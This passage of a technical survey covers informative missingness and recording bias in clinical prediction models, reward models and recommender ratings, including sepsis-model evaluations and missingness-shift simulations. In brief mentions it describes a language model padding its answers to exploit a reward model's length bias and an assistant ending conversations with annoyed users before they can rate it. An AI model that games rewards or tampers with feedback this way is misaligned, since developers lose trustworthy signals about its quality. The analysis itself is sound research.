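A reward model needs a variant of the definition because its input is usually just a prompt and an answer, with no record of how the raters worked. The recording process affects the model through its training labels, so the experiment is to collect labels for the same answers under two conditions, train a model on each set, and compare the scores. Suppose raters with plenty of time split evenly between two equally good answers, while hurried raters choose the longer one 62% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the unhurried choices give neither answer a lead, while the hurried choices give the longer answer a lead of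 0.49 points that comes entirely from the recording process.

### The argument that reliance is a fault

The argument runs as follows:

1. The model's task is to judge the state of the case.
2. The recording signal reflects someone else's judgment of that state.
3. The model will replace that person, direct them, or supply the score that another system learns to maximise.
4. So the signal will be absent or misleading when people most need the model.

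In an invented hospital ward, one patient in ten is deteriorating. The doctor worries about 80% of these patients and 10% of the stable ones, and orders a night-time blood test for half of the patients who cause worry and 5% of the rest. As a result, 41% of deteriorating patients get an order, compared with 9.5% of stable patients. A model given only the orders can estimate the risk of deterioration at 32% for patients with an order and 6.8% for those without, which is much better than estimating 10% for everyone.

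The doctor already knows more than the model's output shows. Among patients the doctor is worried about, 47% are deteriorating, compared with 2.4% of the others, so the output is a less precise version of the doctor's own opinion. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, if the orders carry no information about the patient beyond the clinician's assessment and the model's other inputs, the model's output carries none either.

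The model does worst with the patients the doctor has missed. Of the deteriorating patients who cause no worry, 95% have no order, and the model gives them a risk of 6.8%, below the 10% it would give with no information about the patient. Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, call the possible result an "awareness deadlock". Staff suspect nothing and order no tests, the model gives a low score because there are no tests, and the low score reassures the staff.

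Prasad and colleagues studied sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They cite a model whose developers entered −9,999 whenever a patient had no lactate result, because this improved performance. In their own training sample, 99% of patients with sepsis had a lactate test, compared with 49% of the others, so whether a patient had been tested was informative, whatever the result. But 8% of the sepsis patients waited three hours or more for the test, and during that time such a model would have had only −9,999 in place of a lactate result.

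### How well the premises hold

Many models have a task other than judging the state that the data describes. A manager planning next week's beds needs to know how many patients will stay, and it doesn't matter whether the forecast comes from physiology or from doctors' habits. The case for using recording patterns is strongest for tasks like this. Sisk and colleagues accept that informative recording is a nuisance when estimating the effect of one variable on another, but see it as an opportunity when making predictions. Agniel and colleagues object to calling the effects of hospital routine "noise". In their view, a 4 am order reflects a physician's experience, intuition and examination of the patient, most of which isn't recorded elsewhere in the chart.

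Yang, Jiao and colleagues show that adding an input lowers the best achievable logarithmic loss by exactly the amount of information the input adds about the outcome. This holds whether the information comes from the patient's blood or from the doctor's worry. In the invented ward, a forecaster who discards the orders has to predict 10% for every patient.

Even a good forecast of an event doesn't establish the patient's present state. Yang, Jiao and colleagues give an example in which a later event happens to 30% of one group of patients and 70% of another. Records of the event fit two accounts equally well. If the event happens to every deteriorating patient and to nobody else, 30% and 70% of the groups are deteriorating. If it happens to 80% of deteriorating patients and 20% of the rest, the shares are 17% and 83%.

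The claim that recording reflects somebody's judgment also holds only in part. In Yang, Jiao and colleagues' analysis, the gap between the order rates of deteriorating and stable patients is a product of two differences:

(order rate if worried − order rate if not) × (worry rate if deteriorating − worry rate if stable).

For the invented ward, this is 0.45 × 0.70, or about 0.32. If the ward tests everyone at 4 am, the left-hand difference is zero and a test order doesn't indicate worry. If the doctor can't tell deteriorating patients from stable ones, the other difference is zero. If a hospital rule triggers a test whenever the pulse passes a limit, the order depends directly on the patient's state, even when nobody is worried. A model that relies on such orders doesn't depend on a doctor's suspicion, although the data might look the same.

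When a signal does come from judgment, the quality of the model's predictions depends on the quality of that judgment. In another of Yang, Jiao and colleagues' constructed examples, one group of clinicians judges 90% of patients correctly and another group 60%. A model trained on equal numbers of cases from both predicts a 75% risk whenever a clinician acts, which is too low for the better group's patients and too high for the other group's.

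A model may replace someone's judgment, direct it or be its target, depending on how the model is deployed. The same model can be harmless when used for bed planning but dangerous when used as an alarm.

### Do clinical models only repeat clinicians' suspicions?

Two studies tested how much clinical models depend on judgments that staff have already made. Both measure accuracy by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

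*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) trained models on hospital bills. A bill lists what staff did, such as a chest X-ray or two troponin tests, but contains no results, vital signs or notes. The data covered 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals from 2013 to 2018. The models used demographic details, facts known at admission and charges from the first calendar day. The study compared these models with published ones that had used full records, including notes and results, from 216,221 patients.

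| Outcome | Bills only, AUROC | Full records, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of a week or longer | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The billing models achieved between 78% and 89% of the full-record models' advantage over guessing, even though their data covered less time. A patient who arrived at 11:30 pm, for example, contributed only half an hour of charges.

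This shows that clinicians' actions are enough for fairly accurate predictions, but not that the full-record models depended on them. Sick patients have both worse test results and more orders, so two models can reach similar accuracy from different columns. The bills also indirectly reflect some of the patient's physiology. One sample bill for a heart-attack patient includes aspirin and heparin, which a doctor may well have chosen after seeing test results. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude from the comparison that a model meant to guide decisions about individual patients should first beat the accuracy available from clinicians' actions alone.

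*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) directly tested the timing of predictions from the first version of a sepsis model made by Epic, a large supplier of health-record software. The study covered 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, and sepsis occurred in 4.9% of them. The model produced a score every 20 minutes, and the researchers took each patient's highest score before a given cut-off time. The strictest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which suggested that staff suspected sepsis.

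| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order suggesting treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians acted, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same as among all patients, so the alarm did no better than picking patients at random. The middle row of the table describes the usual way to test a sepsis model, which makes the model look better than it is because staff acted before the patient met the formal criteria in 85% of cases. In a survey described in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, 153 clinicians given vignettes from eight real cases would also have acted early, starting antibiotics an average of 7 hours before the time set by Sepsis-3, a standard definition.

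Only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 reflects reliance on clinicians. Earlier predictions are harder and draw on less data. The median patient with sepsis had 22 orders on file when treatment began and 79 when the criteria were met. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That drop was 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so more than half of the drop in Epic's model might have occurred without any use of orders. The remaining 0.06 is a better estimate of what the orders contributed, but it is rough because the two models also differ in other ways.

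Later studies had mixed results. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) followed the same version through 145,885 visits to two emergency departments and found that the median alert came 0 minutes before sepsis began. Epic's second version did much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits and stays in four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when the cut-off was the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. For the cases it caught, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site.

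So a widely used sepsis model can do more than repeat orders, and the result for the first version doesn't generalise to its successor. But Wong and colleagues' study can't show how the new version handles patients whom everyone overlooked. The study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whom nobody treated didn't count as a case. The study also left out patients who met the criteria within the first hour without a blood count, because the developer considers scores unreliable that early. This removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at the four sites. The new version still uses drug administration, procedures and nursing assessments as inputs, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), and a nurse may act on a worry hours before a doctor orders a culture.

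### Four uses of the same signal

Whether reliance is a fault depends on what happens to the signal once the model is in use.

| Use | The recording signal in use | Is reliance a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting in an unchanged system | Continues as in training | No |
| Advising the person who makes the records | Appears only after that person has acted | Yes, if people take the advice as early or independent |
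| Replacing that person | Disappears, or becomes a fixed routine | Yes |
| Rewarding another model | Shifts as the other model learns | Yes, increasingly so with more training |

Forecasting has many legitimate uses. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest staffing and bed planning. Agniel and colleagues add that insurance claims contain no test results, but researchers using them could guess which results were abnormal by looking for tests that doctors soon repeated.

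Advice to the recorder needs more care, because a long warning time can overstate how useful an alarm is. Suppose a doctor becomes worried at 1 pm and orders a test, the model raises an alarm at 2 pm because of the order, and the patient collapses at midnight. The alarm came ten hours before the collapse but an hour after the doctor became worried. It may still help a colleague who doesn't know about the worry, as CONCERN does when it passes nurses' concerns on to doctors, but it can also mislead. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test, gets a normal result and rules out the disease, while the model keeps its risk estimate high because of the order. The doctor may then order more tests to find out why the estimate is high, and Sisk and colleagues warn that a model that counts tests will use this extra monitoring in its next prediction.

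A model that replaces the recorder, or selects which patients staff should examine, has to work before anyone suspects a problem. Prasad and colleagues tried to build such a model from nine facts that a hospital has for nearly every emergency patient on arrival, such as age, temperature and blood pressure. It reached an AUROC of 0.77 on held-out patients, and 0.83 when they used fewer of these facts but added an indicator of other serious illness and three yes/no questions. The model that coded absent lactate tests as −9,999 had scored 0.93 to 0.97. Because the patients differed, the gap doesn't show exactly how much performance is lost by avoiding the recording signal, but developers should expect to lose some.

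The signal is least dependable when it is used to reward another model. A patient doesn't change in response to a risk score, but training changes a language model's answers in ways that raise their scores. If a reward model gives 0.49 points for length at equal quality, padding is an easy way to raise the score, and training will tend to produce it. This weakens the association between length and quality that was present in the original data.

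### Related faults

Label noise means that some labels are wrong at random. If raters prefer the better of two answers 80% of the time and a software error then flips a fifth of their choices at random, the better answer wins 68% of comparisons. Its lead in the Bradley–Terry model shrinks from 1.39 points to 0.75, but it stays ahead, and more labels make the estimate more precise. Errors that follow the recording process don't cancel out. If hurried raters favor longer answers, collecting more of their comparisons only gives a more precise estimate of that preference.

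Label leakage usually means that a model's inputs contain information that won't exist when it makes a prediction, such as a discharge code in a model meant for use at admission. *LeakBench* (2026), a benchmark for this error, cites a case in which a common accuracy measure for rare outcomes rose from 0.242 to 0.444 when the inputs included such variables. Checking time stamps can catch this error but not reliance on a 4 am order, which is already in the chart when the model runs. Kamran and colleagues, however, apply the term "label leakage" to predictions made after clinicians have begun treatment.

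Ordinary confounding arises when a third factor affects two others. For example, older patients have more tests and are more likely to die, so testing is correlated with death even if tests are harmless. A model that uses age and ignores testing has no fault under the definition above. But if the chart lacks age and the model uses the number of tests as a substitute, it relies on the recording signal, and confounding explains why this worked in training.

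A system tampers with its measurements when its actions change the records. An assistant might learn to end conversations with annoyed users before the rating buttons appear. A hospital model that relies on 4 am orders does not change the records. But a system can both rely on the recording process and tamper with it, because a reward that depends on how users give feedback also rewards behaviour that changes how they give it.

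### Hard cases

The hour of a blood test can be part of the recording signal and also necessary for interpreting the result. The hormone cortisol is normally high in the morning and low around midnight. A model that ignores the hour will give the same healthy person different scores at 8 am and midnight, so its D is not zero. Correcting for the hour makes the two scores similar, so removing the time stamp would increase the influence of timing on the output. This is why the definition fixes the patient's state rather than the test result.

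Longer answers that really are better raise a similar difficulty, because length is part of an answer's content even though a rater's haste is part of the recording process. Suppose a long answer includes a step that a short one leaves out, and that careful raters prefer it 70% of the time but hurried raters 80%. The careful raters' choices give the long answer a reward lead of 0.85 points, and the hurried raters' choices give it a lead of 1.39. Only the extra 0.54 comes from haste. A developer who removes every association between length and reward also removes the 0.85 points that the long answer gets for being better.

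This calculation assumes that the careful raters are right. If they also overrate long answers, part of the 0.85 is an error too, and comparing careful with hurried raters won't reveal it. Detecting it requires evaluating the answers without relying on raters' impressions, such as by running the code or checking the missing step against a known solution.

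## What happens when the recording policy changes after training

When doctors skip a test for patients who seem well, a missing result suggests good health. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) uses cholesterol tests to examine what happens to a model when doctors change this habit. Suppose a practice has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will develop heart disease. Its doctors measure cholesterol in 70 of those 100 and in 270 of the other 900. Heart disease will therefore develop in 20.6% of the 340 patients with a measurement and 4.5% of the 660 without one. A model trained on these records learns that a patient with no measurement is probably well, which is correct for this practice.

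Then a new guideline requires the practice to measure everyone. The same 100 patients will become ill, but all 1,000 now have a measurement. A model that still gives measured patients a 20.6% risk predicts 206 cases, about twice the true number. A missing measurement can also stop indicating lower risk. If a budget cut forces the practice to measure only a random half of its patients, 10% of the unmeasured ones will become ill, while the model still puts their risk at 4.5%.

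Small administrative changes can have this effect. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), a study of bloodstream infections, gives the example of a hospital that makes nurses tick a box for every routine check and counts the ticks in their performance reviews. Under that rule, a gap in the chart may no longer be informative. Similarly, if a model had learned to treat silence as satisfaction, the operator of an AI assistant could cause the same problem by requiring a rating after every answer.

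Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, call a change in the recording policy missingness shift. The joint distribution of the true inputs and the outcome stays the same, and only the rule for recording the inputs changes.

### Groenwold's simulation

Groenwold generated 20,000 artificial patients with two characteristics, P and U, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model can use P if someone has measured it, but it never has access to U. With σ as in the Bradley–Terry formula, the two rules were:

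P(outcome) = σ(−5 + 3P + 5U)

P(value of P is missing) = σ(3 − 2P − 2U − 4PU)

About 34% of the patients had the outcome, and about half had no value for P. For a patient with P = 0.5, the chance of a missing value falls from 88% when U is 0 to 12% when U is 1. A missing value therefore carries information about U that the model can't get any other way.

Groenwold fitted a logistic regression in four ways. Two versions replaced each missing value with a fixed number, either zero or the average of the observed values, and added an indicator that the value was missing. The third, a complete-case analysis, dropped patients with missing values. The fourth used multiple imputation, which fills in missing values with plausible draws from a statistical model. Groenwold then applied each version to 20,000 new patients under four recording policies.

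Each cell below gives the c-statistic, which here equals the AUROC, followed by a measure of average calibration. A calibration of zero is ideal, and a negative number means the predicted risks are too high.

| Handling of gaps | Same policy as in training | Everyone measured | Random half measured | Nobody measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero plus indicator | 0.699; 0.02 | 0.663; −0.47 | 0.541; 0.12 | 0.500; 0.78 |
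| Average plus indicator | 0.699; 0.02 | 0.663; −0.47 | 0.541; 0.21 | – |
| Complete cases only | 0.618; 0.02 | 0.663; −0.47 | 0.662; −0.46 | – |
| Multiple imputation | 0.622; 0.02 | 0.663; 0.20 | 0.663; 0.21 | – |

While the recording policy stayed the same, the versions with an indicator did better than a model trained and tested with no missing values, which scored 0.663. Knowing which values were missing was more useful than having those values would have been, because the gaps reflected U as well as P.

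When everyone was measured, the same versions overestimated risk, predicting roughly 44% on average when the true rate was 34%. The c-statistic can't reveal this error because it measures only how patients are ranked. With P known for everybody and no other input, all four versions rank patients by P and score 0.663. A hospital that monitored only the c-statistic would see a modest fall from 0.699 and miss the inflated risks.

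Random gaps caused the opposite problem. The model predicted a risk of about 20% for patients without a value and about 44% for patients with one, although the true rate was 34% in both groups. These errors largely cancelled out on average, so calibration looked tolerable, but the c-statistic fell to 0.541, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Deleting the indicator column doesn't remove the old recording policy's effect on a model. The complete-case model has no indicator, but it overestimated risk just as much when everyone was measured. It had learned the relation between P and the outcome only from people whom somebody had chosen to measure, and those people had higher values of U.

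The success of multiple imputation, which looks like the safest choice in the table, may be partly artificial. The imputation used the outcome as well as the observed values of P, but a clinic doesn't know the outcome when it needs the prediction. With half the values missing at random, multiple imputation scored 0.663, as high as with none missing. In a dataset with only one usable predictor, this can happen only if the filled-in values contain information about the outcome.

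In *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) recommend first deciding whether the deployed model will accept missing values. If it won't, they advise using multiple imputation for missing values in development and testing. If it will, they advise using the same imputation method at both stages. They found that commonly used combinations of methods gave biased estimates of how well a model would perform in use.

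*Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) describes a trade-off in using the recording pattern to make predictions. The pattern gives a model more information and can make it more accurate, but a change of policy may distort that information enough to cancel the gain. A prediction that correctly averages over the pattern is unaffected by the change. Groenwold's complete-case model shows that correct averaging can be hard, since the model didn't explicitly use the pattern but was still influenced by it. Avoiding inputs that are often missing doesn't fully solve the problem either, because an input that was always present in training may be missing after deployment, as *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) acknowledges.

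### Missingness shift with and without indicators

Zhou and colleagues worked out when a model needs to change at all. Let C be the inputs that every record contains, and let π(r | C) be the probability that a given set r of the other inputs gets recorded. If recording depends only on C, or on nothing, then

P(Y | recorded values, r) = π(r | C) × p(Y, recorded values) / [π(r | C) × p(recorded values)].

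The recording probability appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Patients with the same recorded values and the same gaps therefore have the same risk under the old and new policies. Only the mix of patients changes, which statisticians call covariate shift. A flexible enough model needs no correction if the training data included every pattern of gaps that will occur later. A model that is too simple may need retraining with more weight on the patterns that have become common.

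This result requires that indicators distinguish a missing value from a true zero and that recording depend on nothing outside C. The second requirement is not met in the cholesterol example or Groenwold's simulation, because the decision to measure depends on something absent from the record. As a result, π no longer cancels, and Groenwold's models went wrong even with perfect indicators.

Many real records lack indicators for missing data. Zhou and colleagues found that a regional healthcare provider had marked only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated, although between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received at least one dose. Many of the unmarked patients had probably been vaccinated at a pharmacy or stadium without the provider learning of it, so a blank could mean "not vaccinated" or "vaccinated elsewhere". If the provider added a question about vaccination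 to its intake form, the recorded rate would rise suddenly without any change in the patients.

For this situation the paper assumes underreporting completely at random: each input has a fixed chance m of appearing as zero, regardless of the patient's other characteristics, the outcome or the input's true value. Even this mild kind of gap can ruin a linear model when m changes. Take two inputs and an outcome:

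X₂ = −3X₁ + e

Y = 3X₁ + X₂ + u

where X₁, e and u are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. In training, both inputs are always recorded, and the best linear model predicts 3X₁ + X₂. After deployment nobody records X₁, so it always appears as zero and the model predicts X₂ alone.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = e + u, which has a variance of 2, so always predicting the mean of Y gives a mean squared error of 2. The old model's error is 3X₁ + u, which has a variance of 10, so it does five times worse than the constant guess. It had relied on X₁ to cancel the swings in X₂. Replacing both 3s with 10s makes it about 50 times worse, and larger coefficients increase the ratio without limit.

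The remedy uses labelled records from the old policy and unlabelled records from the new one. For each input j, let ρⱼ be the share of non-zero values under the new policy divided by the share under the old. This ratio equals (1 − m_new) / (1 − m_old). The best linear weights under the new policy are then

β_new = E[X̃_new X̃_newᵀ]⁻¹ (ρ ⊙ E[X̃_old Y]),

where X̃ stands for the inputs as recorded and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. (The paper's statement of the formula prints 1 − ρ in place of ρ, but its derivation gives ρ.)

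In one example, two tests measure the same quantity Z, and Y equals Z plus noise, where Z and the noise each have variance 1. The old policy records the first test for 10% of patients and the second for 90%, and the new policy swaps these rates. The model trained under the old policy gives the two tests weights of 0.11 and 0.99. Under the new policy, its error is 1.73, compared with 2 for always predicting the mean and 1.10 for the best linear model.

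To adjust the model, an analyst takes the old average products of each test with Y, which are 0.1 and 0.9, and multiplies them by the ratios ρ. These are 9 and 1/9, so the new averages are 0.9 and 0.1. The formula then gives weights of 0.99 and 0.11, which are the best for the new policy.

The analyst never learns how much is missing under either policy. A recorded vaccination rate of 25% could mean that half the patients are vaccinated and half of those go unrecorded, or that a quarter are vaccinated and all are recorded. The ratio of new to old recording rates, ρ, is enough to adapt the model. If every input is recorded less often under the new policy, an even simpler method works for any type of model. The analyst deletes a share 1 − ρ of the old non-zero values at random and retrains. This fails when some inputs become more complete, because nobody can restore values the old policy never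 captured.

The adjustment made predictions worse on real patient data. Zhou and colleagues trained linear models to predict death within 48 hours at one hospital in the eICU database and applied them at another. With the adjustment, the AUROC fell from 0.593 to 0.540 in one direction and from 0.576 to 0.556 in the other, and the mean squared error roughly tripled in both. The two hospitals probably differed in their patients as well as their records, and doctors don't skip tests at random, so the method's assumptions almost certainly failed. The researchers suggest that the method suits a sudden clerical change at a single institution, such as the new intake form.

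### How well the gains survive a change of setting

Singh, Sato and Ohkuma (2021), in *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care*, tested whether indicators still help at a second hospital. They trained two versions of a neural network using 48,336 records from two public competitions. Both received patients' measurements, with zeros replacing missing values, and one also received indicators.

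| Task | Tested on | AUROC without indicators | AUROC with indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | Same hospital system | 0.830 | 0.842 |
| Length of stay, split at three days | Same hospital system | 0.737 | 0.814 |
| Sepsis at any time, from the whole record | Different hospital system | 0.889 | 0.907 |
| Sepsis, predicted every hour | Different hospital system | 0.766 | 0.757 |

Indicators helped most with length of stay, which is largely an administrative outcome. They also helped identify sepsis at the second hospital when the network had the whole record. Singh and colleagues conclude that the indicators don't hinder generalisation in such retrospective tasks. But a whole record includes tests that staff ordered after they had recognised the sepsis. Also, in both hospitals' data, almost every patient still in the data after three days had sepsis. A model could use that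 pattern at both hospitals without learning much about the patients at either.

The advantage disappeared in hourly prediction, which is closer to bedside use. The difference of 0.009 is small and the confidence intervals overlap, so the result is better evidence of no benefit than of harm. The version with indicators caught some cases earlier but also raised more false alarms. The study didn't test the sepsis models on held-out patients from the first hospital, so it can't show how much of the gain the models lost when moved to another hospital.

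The sepsis competition also tested entries on data from a third hospital system, which the entrants never saw. Singh and colleagues report that scores dropped substantially there, and that they dropped more for entries using elaborate versions of the indicators than for entries using simple ones or none. The entries differed in many other ways, but this is what we would expect if the elaborate features had captured local recording habits.

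A larger study, *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models* (Sun, Engelhard and colleagues, 2024), measured the benefit in 105,198 admissions to Duke University Hospital from 2014 to 2016. Every 12 hours, its models predicted whether a patient on an ordinary ward would die or move to intensive care in the next 12 hours. Staff had measured lactate in 40% of the patients who deteriorated and 14% of the others, and oxygen pressure in arterial blood in 71% and 16%.

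Without laboratory data, the three types of model in the study had AUROCs of 0.64, 0.715 and 0.732. Adding 12 laboratory tests generally improved all three, and the methods for handling missing results that treated gaps as informative did best. For two of the three types, the best method carried earlier results forward and filled the remaining gaps with a normal value, which assumes that a patient who wasn't tested was probably well. The worst method for every type was an imputation that assumed the values were missing at random.

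Sun and colleagues trained and tested on different patients from the same hospital and the same years, so the gains apply only while Duke's doctors keep ordering tests as they did then. They found good evidence that the signal exists but did not test how long it lasts.

If recording habits are so local, it may seem safer to leave them out of a model. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) tested this idea within one hospital in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*. At weekends, staff ordered fewer kinds of test for patients who went on to do well. The researchers trained one set of models on weekday admissions and another on an equal number of weekend admissions, then tested both on the same weekend patients. They used the difference in c-statistic between the two sets to measure how much performance was lost by applying the weekday models to weekend patients.

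Averaged over all time horizons, the loss was 0.016 for a network that ignored when and whether tests happened. It was 0.011 both for a network that received this information as inputs and for one that also had to predict which test would come next and when. Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that ignoring the recording process makes models less transferable. However, the standard deviations were around 0.01, so the experiment can't separate these methods reliably. It still undercuts the common belief that leaving the information out makes a model safer. A weekend is also a mild change, since the laboratory and many of the staff stay the same, and a new testing guideline could have a much larger effect.

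Differences between hospitals can also disappear in a combined test set. In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) studied models that output a set of possible outcomes (death, survival, both or neither) designed to contain the true one for 90% of patients. They set separate thresholds for patients with and without a chosen measurement. This brought the worst-served group closer to 90% in all six combinations of dataset and model, by a median of 1.9 percentage points.

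In an analysis of 82 hospitals' data, one test hospital at a time, the improvement shrank for all three types of model, and for one it became a loss. In the combined results, hospitals whose prediction sets contained the truth too often had offset hospitals whose sets missed it too often. Separate thresholds can handle a change in how many patients lack a measurement, but not a change in what kind of patient lacks it. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) makes the related point that a model may generalise to new patients but not to new measurement practices.

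### Retraining on records that the model has changed

A model can itself change what gets recorded. Groenwold points out that once doctors know that measuring cholesterol affects a patient's risk score, they may think differently about whether to measure it. Their habits may not change much if the model is a program that flags high-risk patients inside the electronic record, because they may not know what inputs it uses. A printed score chart lists its inputs, so doctors can respond to them.

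There is still little evidence from working systems. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) examined records from BEACON, a deployed model that predicts organ failure, and found that its output depended partly on how recently staff had ordered laboratory tests. The developers had anticipated this, but an earlier test that simulated evenly spaced measurements on stored data had found only a minor effect. The researchers also looked at lactate orders around the time of BEACON's alarms for circulatory failure to see whether the alarms were prompting tests. As they note, the patient's decline could instead prompt both the alarm and the order, and timing alone can't show which explanation is right.

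Developers often respond to a change by retraining the model. This works reasonably well if the outcome is known for everyone, as deaths usually are. In the cholesterol example, a model retrained only on records from after the guideline learns that measured patients have a 10% risk. A model retrained on one year from before and one year from after learns from 1,340 measured patients, of whom 170 became ill, and predicts 12.7%. That is still too high, but the error shrinks as the old records make up less of the data.

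Retraining can make matters worse when the label itself depends on the recording policy. Imagine two groups of 1,000 patients each, and suppose 10% of each group have a disease that only a test can reveal. A clinic can afford 800 tests. At first it tests 500 patients in group A and 300 in group B, chosen at random within each group, and finds 50 cases in A and 30 in B. A model that treats untested patients as healthy would estimate the risk at 5% in A and 3% in B.

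The clinic then gives all 800 tests to group A, which has the higher predicted risk. It finds 80 cases in A and none in B, so the retrained model puts the risks at 8% and 0%. These predictions match the records exactly, and the clinic finds 80 cases in each round, so neither the model's fit to the records nor the case count reveals the problem. After the first round, an analyst could still have discovered that 10% of tested patients in each group were ill. In the second round, no one in B is tested, so positivity fails and the new records contain nothing that could correct the model.

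The loop can also remove the cases a model was most confident about. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) used Stanford hospital records to simulate models that flag laboratory tests with predictable results, so that doctors can cancel them and spare patients a blood draw. A cancelled test produces no result to check the prediction against. The remaining tests are mostly those with results that are hard to predict, so the model's accuracy on them doesn't measure its accuracy on all orders.

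In a different version of the loop, the model supplies some of the labels. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) describes a system that starts with examples labelled by people and grows its training set in rounds. At round t,

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ ∪ {m new examples labelled by people} ∪ {k new examples labelled by the previous model}.

The developers retrain on Sₜ, deploy the new model and repeat. The inputs always come from the same distribution (an image-tagging program, for example, doesn't affect which photos people take), so only the source of the labels changes. Even so, in the paper's experiments, retraining on the later data made image classifiers both more accurate and more biased, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen steady improvement.

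## User feedback that arrives only for some answers

Users rate only some of an AI assistant's answers, just as doctors order blood tests for only some patients. Whether the user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down is the content signal, and the fact that they clicked at all is a recording signal. Unlike a patient, whose doctor orders the test, the user decides whether to record their own problem.

A rating depends on three choices. The developer's system chooses which answer to show, the user chooses whether to react, and the user also chooses when, perhaps leaving nine answers unrated and clicking on the tenth. For an answer at turn t of a conversation,

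P(R = 1) = P(shown | X) × P(reaction | shown, X, Y*, t).

An answer that the system never shows can't get a rating, so positivity fails for it. Wherever reactions depend on Y*, the ratings are also missing not at random. Timing is usually the easiest to correct for, because the log contains the turn number. Users also write the prompts whose answers they judge, which causes a separate identification problem.

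### Ratings that listeners chose to give

Music and film recommenders had this problem long before chatbots did. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2007) reports a study of it among listeners to LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, who joined through a link in the player between 22 August and 12 September 2006. Each participant heard clips of ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000 and rated them from 1 to 5. The researchers compared these ratings with the ones the same people had already chosen to give in normal use. In all, 35,786 people took part, and the main analysis used the 5,400 who had at least ten earlier ratings of songs in the set.

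Ratings of 4 and 5 were many times rarer among the random songs than among the songs that people had chosen to rate. About 1,700 ratings were of songs that the same person had rated both by choice and as a random song, and the two ratings mostly agreed. So the difference arose because listeners had left most of the songs they disliked unrated, not because they rated more harshly in the study.

The researchers also asked participants how often they rate songs they hate, feel neutral about or love. Separately, they used 400 participants' ratings of randomly chosen songs to estimate the chance that a song has a rating, given what the listener thinks of it. The table matches the five survey answers to the five rating values.

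| Listener's opinion | Say they rate such songs "very often" | Estimated chance that such a song has a rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1, hate | 77.6% | 1.4% |
| 2, don't like | 64.2% | 1.1% |
| 3, neutral | 36.5% | 2.7% |
| 4, like | 72.6% | 6.3% |
| 5, love | 93.9% | 22.5% |

The two columns don't match for hated songs. Most listeners said they rate them very often, yet only an estimated 1.4% of such songs had a rating. This is probably because the survey asked about songs people hear, while the estimates cover every song in the set. Listeners could steer their stations towards music they liked, so LaunchCast seldom played them songs they hated. Much of the selection therefore probably happened before listeners decided whether to rate a song.

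These rates can distort an average badly. Suppose a listener's opinions of the 1,000 songs are split evenly across the ratings from 1 to 5, so the true average is 3. At the estimated rates, the listener would actually rate about 68 songs and give 45 of them a 5, so the recorded average would be 4.4.

Marlin and colleagues then trained two models on chosen ratings and tested them on random ones. The model that treated missing ratings as missing at random was off by 1.21 points on average, and the model that used the estimated chances in the table was off by 0.71. The second result is a best case because it relied on random ratings from the 400 other participants. When the second model learned the chances itself, with the estimates only as a starting guide, it beat the simple model by much less and tended to treat almost every missing rating as a 2.

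The choice of test songs can reverse the ranking of models. *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data* (Marlin and Zemel, 2009) compared five methods using data from 15,400 users, with about 250,000 ratings of songs the users chose and 54,000 ratings of songs picked at random. A model that ignored the selection predicted ratings best on held-out songs that users had chosen to rate, but the two models that accounted for the selection did best on the random songs. A company with only volunteered ratings would have picked the wrong model because its own tests would have ranked that model first.

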